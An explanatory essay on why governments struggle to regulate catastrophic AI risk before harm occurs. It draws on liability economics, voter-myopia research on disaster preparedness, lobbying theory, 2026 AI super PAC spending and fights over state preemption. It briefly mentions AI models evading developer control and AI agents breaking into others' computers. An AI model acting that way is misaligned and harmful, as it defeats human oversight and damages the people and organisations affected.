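# AI catastrophic risk as a public-interest issue, and why governments find it hard to act before harm occurs

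## Background: law before harm, law after harm, and the public interest

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to mass death or many billions of dollars in losses. Some prominent researchers and company founders think this chance is high enough that governments should impose safety rules before any such harm occurs. Other experts think it is remote, or too speculative to legislate on. Governments have often written safety laws only after a disaster made the danger clear. Acting earlier means accepting definite burdens today to prevent a harm that may never come. Economists, lawyers and political scientists were studying why this is hard long before anyone applied the question to AI.

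Some laws now put numbers on the word "catastrophic". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, has one of the clearest definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The statute uses a proxy, more than 10^26 computing operations in training.)

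Size alone does not meet the definition. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It is narrower than ordinary usage because a slow loss of millions of jobs to AI would not count. It is also broader, since its threshold is 50 people. A single airliner can carry several times that many, while many of those who warn about AI have in mind deaths in the millions or human extinction.

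### Two ways to control a danger

Regulation before harm (*ex ante*) restricts an activity before it has injured anyone, as licences, compulsory tests and speed limits do. Regulation after harm (*ex post*) responds to an injury with a lawsuit, a penalty or a new rule. An inspector can fine a factory for a missing guard rail before anyone falls, but a court will examine the factory's negligence only after someone has fallen. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this gives negligence law a cost advantage, because society pays for the examination only when harm has occurred. That advantage is worth much less when the first case might be a catastrophe.

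Liability also affects behaviour before harm occurs, because the prospect of paying damages changes what people do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard argument. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The socially best level of care minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the firm pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected costs are also *x + p(x)h*, and it chooses that level of care. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, the firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the socially best level, the firm meets it, because doing so is cheaper than being liable.

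In the ideal case, law after harm prevents accidents as well as a perfect regulator would. Under strict liability, no official needs to know the right precaution, because a court only needs to observe the harm. Anyone who argues for rules in advance therefore has to explain why liability falls short of this ideal.

Even in theory, negligence law is flawed because it examines how carefully a firm did something and mostly ignores how much of it the firm did. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care. A developer might take every customary precaution while training a new model, and a negligence suit would still be a poor way to decide whether the developer should have trained the model at all, or so soon.

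### When liability fails

The more serious failures are practical. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell identified four considerations that determine the choice between lawsuits and rules: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. On these grounds, Shavell thought it broadly sensible that societies leave the typical tort mainly to the courts and directly regulate many health and environmental hazards.

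*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier. Some of what developers know is tacit and hard to pass on, even where the law requires them to share it. This gap in knowledge is a reason to favour liability over rules set in advance, because an official who tried to prescribe how to train a safe model would probably get it wrong. It is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to disclose what they know. The developers' advantage is also only relative, since they can know more than any regulator and still understand their own models badly.

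The chance that a developer will escape suit, by contrast, favors law that acts before harm. Suppose that someone uses a model's advice to make and release a pathogen. The direct culprit is a criminal, probably without money, and victims who sue the developer would have to show that the model's help made a difference. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares this with medicine, where courts sometimes cannot determine causation even in controlled settings, and predicts far worse trouble with autonomous systems unless developers document their work thoroughly. When injurers sometimes escape liability, economists suggest raising the damages, so that a firm with a one-in-four chance of being held liable pays four times the harm when it is. But that only works if the firm can afford the higher damages, and in the cases at issue here it may not be able to pay even for the harm itself.

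Litigation is expensive. According to Shavell, administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise puts the victims' share at roughly half, against an estimated 85% under the US vaccine injury compensation programme. But lawsuits cost money only when something has gone wrong, while regulators need constant funding, which would normally favour the courts for rare accidents. With frontier AI, there are so few developers to supervise that this difference in cost hardly matters next to the possible harm.

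That leaves the ability to pay, which deserves a worked example.

### What a firm cannot lose

A developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident. A $100 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%.

Spending the $100 million is clearly worthwhile for society, because it cuts the expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million. But the firm can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss falls only from $100 million to $50 million. That saving is less than the $100 million it would have to spend, so the firm declines. In the notation above, society minimises *x + p(x)h* while the firm minimises *x + p(x)A*, where *A* is the firm's assets and is much smaller than *h*.

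Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The managers in the example are not reckless or misinformed. They may agree with the public about every probability and still decline, because $450 million of the $500 million gain goes to strangers who have no contract with the firm and would never collect from it.

The firm in this example owns $10 billion and would accept the precaution if it owned more than $20 billion. Several developers are now worth far more than that. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, among three American firms that might go public that year at over $1 trillion. A company with a trillion dollars to lose would bear the whole $100 billion loss, so it would take the precaution. But a market valuation is mostly a bet on future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy those profits just when the victims'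 claims arrived. The problem also depends on the size of the harm relative to the firm's assets. If every figure were a hundred times larger, a trillion-dollar firm would decline a $10 billion precaution that would save society $50 billion. In the case of human extinction, no amount of assets would help, because nobody would be left to sue.

This gap between what society gains and what the firm gains is the core of the public-interest case for rules before harm. Calling AI risk a public-interest issue means claiming that it concerns everyone's safety and that private parties will not manage it well enough on their own. A second reason to expect this is that safety from a catastrophe is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's protection does not use up another's and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. A lower chance of an engineered pandemic benefits people who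 have never used an AI product. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for this safety, and each developer would prefer that its rivals paid for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that safety research has a similar problem, because the developer who pays for a discovery cannot keep competitors from using it.

### Reputation, insurance and existing law

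The main reply is that firms already have plenty of reasons to be careful, and that regulators make mistakes too.

The firm in the example above cares only about the money it has today, but real companies also care about future profits, and their founders care about their own standing. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. Trout guesses not, and was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main thing distorting the industry's choices. This is a fair criticism of any case for regulation that rests entirely on the arithmetic above. But it gives opponents of regulation little support, because the forces Trout considers at least as important, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, also lead companies to take too little care over catastrophic risks.

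Concern for reputation is most likely to make companies fix failures that are frequent and visible. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers, and the company that fixes the problem wins business. Rare catastrophes give no such feedback, and when one occurs the whole industry suffers, so a careless firm can benefit from its rivals' caution without matching it. American nuclear operators learned this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, later tied it to the insurer they jointly owned, and by Trout's account achieved unusually effective self-regulation. But they did so only after the accident, and their efforts were backed by a federal regulator that could revoke a licence.

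Insurance is another substitute, because an insurer can act as a private regulator by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, or refusing them cover. If the $10 billion developer in the earlier example buys a policy that pays victims up to $20 billion once its own assets run out, a fair premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The precaution then saves the firm $100 million on the premium and $50 million on its own expected loss, which together exceed the $100 million it costs.

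The insurer can set premiums that reward care only if it can see how careful the firm is. Someone also has to make the purchase compulsory, because the firm has no reason to buy a policy that protects only people whose losses it would never have paid.

The market is also small compared with the danger. Trout estimates that the most cover any company can assemble is about $20 billion. He expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from AI. Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also warns there that a severe incident could do more damage than all insurers together have the money or the knowledge to cover,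 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the law to require major developers to carry catastrophe cover, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. That requirement would itself be a rule imposed before harm. Insurance may replace detailed safety regulation, but probably not without legislation.

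Existing negligence law has some force. Courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that companies are exposed to liability if they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and promise to follow such standards, then neglect basic measures. By that reasoning, Anthropic's warning to investors could one day help a plaintiff. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that negligence by a developer is extremely hard to prove while models are so poorly understood, and that a firm using the industry's standard measures is unlikely to be liable, so it gains little by inventing better ones. Both accounts can be true, because the threat of a lawsuit may bring less careful developers up to the industry's norm but do little to raise the norm itself, which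 is the main concern with a new technology.

Regulators also make mistakes. The precaution in the example is worth its $100 million cost only if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If an official requires it believing that it halves a 1% risk, but it only lowers the risk to 0.95%, society spends $100 million for an expected gain of $50 million. Nobody has measured either probability for AI, so regulators are likely to make mistakes of this kind, and may require too little precaution as well as too much. Firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Judges make mistakes too, and *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models a world in which both courts and regulators are fallible.

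Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that a society generally does best to use both, which seems the most reasonable view here. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone does because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. The practical dispute about AI is over how much regulation to add to existing liability, and how soon.

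### The position in December 2026

Some of that regulation is now in force. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes binding duties in the European Union for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It also describes Chinese rules that require assessments before release, although these mainly target harmful content and security rather than catastrophe. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but no known incident has caused deaths or losses close to those in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

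## Why elections reward relief more than prevention

The developer in the earlier example turned down a worthwhile precaution because most of the benefit would have gone to strangers. A government has less excuse for doing so, since those strangers include its voters, but politicians also have their own incentives to wait.

Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a city and doing $10 billion of damage. A levee that would stop the flood costs $1 billion and lasts fifty years. It prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, or $5 billion over its life. Discounting at 3% a year brings that down to about $2.6 billion, still more than twice the levee's cost.

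The mayor who builds the levee must raise taxes or cut other programmes now, and everybody notices. The chance of getting through a four-year term without a flood is 0.99^4, or about 96%, so the mayor will very likely stand for re-election with a large bill and no benefit that residents have seen. There is a 60% chance that no flood comes in the whole fifty years, in which case the levee may always look like a waste. If a flood does come, the levee holds, and residents see a high river and dry streets. They never see the $10 billion of damage it prevented, and some will doubt that the damage was ever likely, as people did after programmers fixed the year-2000 computer bug and little went wrong.

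The mayor who builds nothing can spend the billion on things that voters enjoy immediately, and has a 96% chance of a term without a disaster. If a disaster does happen, the mayor will have to answer for it, but can also be seen handing out aid.

Even voters who understood all this might side with the second mayor. The levee is expected to save $400 million within one term, less than half its price, so it appeals only to people who care about later decades. Governments may therefore neglect prevention because of voter myopia, which means giving too little weight to anything beyond the near future. Or voters may care about the future but be unable to see what prevention has done for them. Publicity might fix that lack of visibility, but it would do little about myopia.

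### What voters rewarded

The standard evidence for voter myopia comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper combines the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending for nearly all of the 3,141 counties in the United States. Some of that spending was relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and the rest was preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

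They then estimated how the vote share of the president's party varied with each kind of spending per head over the three years before an election, controlling for the damage the county had suffered and the party's previous result there. In effect, the method compares each county with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between counties. It also removes the effects of anything that moved the whole country in a given year, such as a recession.

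When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly below zero, with a margin of error that included zero but excluded any effect close to that of relief. Federal budgets fit these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

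Healy and Malhotra estimated the cost of this imbalance by comparing the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. An extra 1% of preparedness spending was associated with about 0.1% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while two cycles of preparedness cost only $670 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Projects keep reducing damage after that, which brings the total saving to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and 6% yearly depreciation.

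The $15 figure is an average over everything the government funded. The government probably funded the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. Even at $3 saved per dollar spent, preparedness would be a good investment, and voters ignored it.

Simple short-sightedness is a rather poor explanation for why voters ignored preparedness spending. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better than longer ones, and large projects did no better than small ones. The recipient did matter, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for collective goods such as clearing debris.

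Voters did not reward public works even after a disaster. Nearly all preparedness spending goes to public works, with only 0.4% going to individuals, so part of the apparent preference for relief over prevention may be a preference for direct payments. This is discouraging for AI policy, because safety rules do not pay voters directly.

County results also cannot show what voters were thinking. Someone who wants levees but has never heard of the grant that paid for one will vote just like someone who thinks levees are a waste. Many voters probably had not heard of such grants. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of how much news coverage either received.

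Relief does not always win votes, either. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. News coverage had focused on the bungled early response.

### Asking voters what they want

Voters appear to value preparedness more in surveys than in elections. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. That is about fifteen times its actual share, since by Bechtel and Mannino's count the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. They present the result, correctly, as a preference for spending less than half on preparedness, but it is also a preference for spending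 a much larger share on it than the government did.

Contrary to expectations, people who had lived through disasters did not want more preparedness, whether exposure was measured by their own accounts or by official records of injuries and damage in their county. Patience was a better predictor, though a weak one, with the most patient respondents giving about two percentage points more to preparedness than the least patient. A first AI disaster may therefore not turn its victims into supporters of prevention.

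Concern also fades. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans in which 30% of residents, in late 2006, named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection first. (One poll counted two priorities and the other counted one, so the comparison exaggerates the fall.)

Information modestly increased support for preparedness in Bechtel and Mannino's survey. One randomly chosen group read that better preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave $5.25 million more to preparedness than the control group, which gave $44.4 million on average. In another experiment, respondents were asked about a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage on a river that floods once every ten years. Support was already about 63 on a 100-point scale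 when the dam cost $14 million, and it was less than five points higher when the dam cost $2 million. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to both messages.

Politicians may be underestimating voters' interest in prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, explains that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief and expect it to do more for their re-election.

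*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that voters are myopic. Its surveys covered 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic had faded from the news. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. The 2023 respondents were slightly less keen on extra spending for either purpose but still strongly favoured prevention.

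People will endorse almost anything sensible in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues tried several ways of making the answers harder to give:

- Before mentioning prevention at all, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention unprompted, and 33% brought up relief.
- They showed respondents arguments for each side. Support for putting prevention first fell from 0.80 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who had also read the case for relief. It remained well above support for putting relief first.
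- They described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or for relief, or who had refused to. Raising spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

The paper also examines real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American states held 11 general-election referendums, proposed by legislatures, that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects in a similar period. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because one more defeat would have put the rate slightly below the general average. Only one of the measures, a Californian flood-protection bond in 2006, had a statewide poll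 beforehand. The poll showed 60% support, and 64% voted yes. But Californians were voting a year after Hurricane Katrina, and the measure's supporters cited Katrina in their argument on the ballot.

### Why the votes and the surveys disagree

The two sets of results would be consistent if voters want prevention but rarely find out who has provided it. A survey tells respondents how much the governor spent and on what. A real voter would have to notice a flood-control grant worth a dollar or two a head and remember it on election day. Gilens and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They claim only that voters reward prevention more than relief when both are equally visible, which is almost never the case. Flood victims also demand help loudly, while the far larger number of people a levee would protect favour it only mildly and do not press for it.

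Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, provides a rough check. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders, so residents were more likely to hear about it. According to Healy and Malhotra, the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties involved than elsewhere. They could not rule out other differences between the counties, so this is only weak evidence. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Officials there credited the programme with helping to limit the damage.

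Researchers could test this better by publicising real prevention projects in some randomly chosen districts but not others, then comparing how incumbents fared. If publicity made no difference, the idea that voters are myopic would again look much more plausible. The surveys so far show fairly convincingly that voters like the idea of prevention, but not that a politician can count on votes for it.

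### When voters cannot tell prevention from waste

Even voters who know about prevention spending, want protection and care about the future might be right to punish the politician who provides that protection. Gailmard and Patty (2019) derive this result in *Preventing Prevention* from a formal model of elections in which only politicians know their own motives.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose that one politician in five is self-serving and always builds prevention projects, because the contracts go to friends. The rest are honest and build only when the danger is real, which is 30% of the time. Voters can see the construction but can't judge the danger.

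Out of 100 politicians, all 20 of the self-serving ones build, and so do 24 of the 80 honest ones. A politician who builds therefore has a 45% chance (20 out of 44) of being self-serving, compared with 20% for an untried challenger. Voters who want honest government should replace politicians who build and keep those who don't, since all the self-serving ones build.

Honest politicians who want to stay in office can also see that building preventive works looks suspicious to voters, so some stop even when the danger is real. Building then looks more suspicious still, and eventually self-serving politicians hold back too, until almost nobody builds. Gailmard and Patty's model has an equilibrium of this kind, in which voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, re-elect them at very high rates anyway, and would punish any who spent more. Relief mostly avoids this problem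 because voters can see the ruined houses and know that help is needed.

The survey by Gilens and colleagues counts against this model of voters to some extent. Respondents thought the risk of corruption a fairly weak reason to prefer relief, and they rewarded the governor who spent on prevention even though they were not told what the money had bought. But they were also not told that the governor might have had bad motives or that the project might have been useless, and a real opponent would have suggested both.

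In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the survey, says spending on prevention is unlikely to cause a backlash if it is not wasteful, both parties back the project, and officials explain what losses it will prevent. Voters often cannot check for waste themselves. Support from both parties may help them judge, because the opposition has a strong incentive to expose a bad project, so its agreement is some evidence that the project is sound.

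### When governments do invest in the long term

Democracies do sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find the conditions that make this possible. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the three conditions Jacobs identified.

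Long-term investment is less likely when any of three conditions is missing. Politicians need some electoral safety, so that a temporary loss of popularity won't end their careers. Political elites need to agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and that the risk of failure is low. Organised groups that would bear the costs must find the investment attractive enough compared with their other options. If institutions make it easy to shift the costs onto somebody else, these groups will probably do that instead.

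This account gives voters a smaller role than the disaster studies do. A politician with a safe seat may be free to invest in the future and still not do so, because nobody can agree on what would work. For AI, agreement on what would work looks like the hardest condition to meet. Pension planners can predict fairly well how many people will be retired in thirty years, because those people are already alive. Experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, and those who think it is also disagree about which rules would prevent it.

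Elections may discourage prevention, but governments seem to plan worse without them. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) finds that democracies have, on average, served their citizens' long-term interests better than autocracies have, even after adjusting for a wide range of other differences between countries.

### From floods to a hazard with no record

Most of this research concerns floods, storms and other familiar disasters, but successful prevention should be about as hard to see with AI. If safety rules prevent a catastrophe, nobody will be able to point to it, and the companies that paid for the tests can say their models were never dangerous.

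In some respects the problem is worse for AI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness only because the United States has disasters every year, and no one can make a similar estimate for AI catastrophes. The survey messages that worked also relied on past disasters. Bechtel and Mannino told people about Katrina, and Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses could build support for preparedness without asking people to make difficult predictions. Advocates of AI rules have no comparable losses to cite and must argue from predictions, so their messages will probably have smaller effects than the disaster studies found. Even if AI rules poll well, they may win politicians few votes, as seems to be the case with flood defences.

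Without a historical record, voters can easily read too much into years without a catastrophe. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and that it is zero. After four years without one, the voter should still think there is about a 49% chance that the 1% figure is right. A quiet term is therefore almost no evidence either way, but opponents of the rules can use it as an effective argument against them. Legislators who support AI rules also find it harder to dispel the suspicion of waste than a mayor who builds flood defenses. The mayor can show residents a century of river levels, while the legislators have to ask voters to trust one group of experts over another.

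The political value of relief depends on the size of the disaster. An AI incident that barely met California's definition would be smaller than many hurricanes, and a government could compensate the victims and take the usual credit. After a catastrophe that killed millions, relief payments would be irrelevant. That removes one reward for waiting, but it does little to make prevention attractive to a politician who expects any disaster to happen in someone else's term.

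Disaster preparedness and AI safety laws differ most in who pays for them. Preparedness costs public money, and much of the argument about voters' reluctance assumes that they will notice the expense. A law that makes AI developers test their models and report incidents costs taxpayers very little, and its immediate costs fall on a small number of companies, which will certainly notice them. A legislator who votes for such a law therefore has less to fear from myopic voters than a mayor who builds a levee. Voter myopia can explain why there is little reward for passing the law, but it is a weaker explanation for why legislators would actively resist it.

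## Lobbying, and competition between states

Companies that would pay for a safety law have good reason to organise against it, while most of the people it would protect have little reason to organise for it. Suppose a law costs five AI developers $100 million a year each and spares 260 million American adults an expected loss of $5 a year each. The public gains $1.3 billion a year and the developers lose $500 million, so the law is worth having. But if $5 million of lobbying cuts the chance of its passing by ten percentage points, a developer saves an expected $10 million in the first year alone. A citizen who spends an evening reading the bill uses more than $5 worth of time, and would get the same protection by leaving the work to others.

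The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones, even when the large group has more to gain in total. The public is at a further disadvantage when nobody has been hurt yet. After a plane crash, the victims' families can find one another, hire lawyers and testify, but the future victims of an AI catastrophe cannot organise in this way because they do not know who they are.

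In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who benefits:

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: only the opponents organise, as with car-safety and pollution rules |
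| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly, as with many subsidies | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides, as with state pensions |

A law that makes frontier developers test their models and report incidents imposes costs on a few companies, while its benefits are spread across the public. Such laws can pass, but they usually need somebody to take up the public's cause, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

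Other AI policies fit elsewhere in the table. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, points out that restraining AI development would also delay better diagnoses, medicines and harvests. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he expects oncologists, farmers and teachers to oppose such restraint, which makes the policy closer to majoritarian politics. Data centres differ from both because their neighbours bear much of the cost and are aware of it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections.

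### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

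The political network Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

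These are some of the contests they entered, with amounts from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
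| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
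| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Neither network could claim much of a victory. In October, even before the results, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reported. (Some headlines gave a total of $250 million for technology money, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry, by the count in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.)

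The results are weak evidence about whether the money changed votes. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but Republicans did badly in general. The networks also mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

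The New York primary drew the most money. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and his defeat could have warned other legislators against writing similar laws. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. This kind of super PAC aims to deter legislators. As Sledge describes it, the AI groups copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a super PAC builds a huge fund and uses it to punish candidates who oppose the rules its backers prefer, while giving money to allies in both parties. Any success would be hard to see, because election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill. Legislators probably have less to fear after November.

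### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's demand for a single national standard is a demand for preemption, a federal law or order that displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the states acted first. State legislators introduced about 370 AI measures in 2026, by Koonin's count. There is a reasonable case for preemption, because fifty sets of rules can multiply paperwork without making anyone safer, and small companies are least able to handle it. The case is much weaker if Congress does not replace the state laws with federal rules.

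The first attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing them to a budget bill. The ban would have put nothing in their place, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a uniform standard.

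In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal AI framework that would override state laws for only three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Meanwhile, states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since the December order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

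A ban on state laws with no federal replacement is close to client politics in Wilson's table, since a few companies gain and everyone else bears a little more risk. Such measures often pass with little public attention. This one failed by a nearly unanimous vote, probably because it also threatened the powers of governors and state legislators, who were already organised and belonged to both parties.

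### When companies ask for regulation

Olson's theory does not easily explain why a company would pay to have itself regulated, as Anthropic seems to be doing. A cynical explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps competitors out. Safety rules can keep competitors out even if nobody mentions competition. If the lawyers and testers needed for compliance cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%.

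Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally and had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could use in public. In the AI debate, safety researchers would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers.

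David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called a plan for federal oversight of frontier developers "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the plan in November. Sacks also objected to an earlier draft bill, which he described as written by Anthropic. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, a tenth of California's threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

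The objection to a fixed computing threshold has merit, because start-ups will pass any fixed number as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could raise the number over time or exempt companies with low revenue. California's SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

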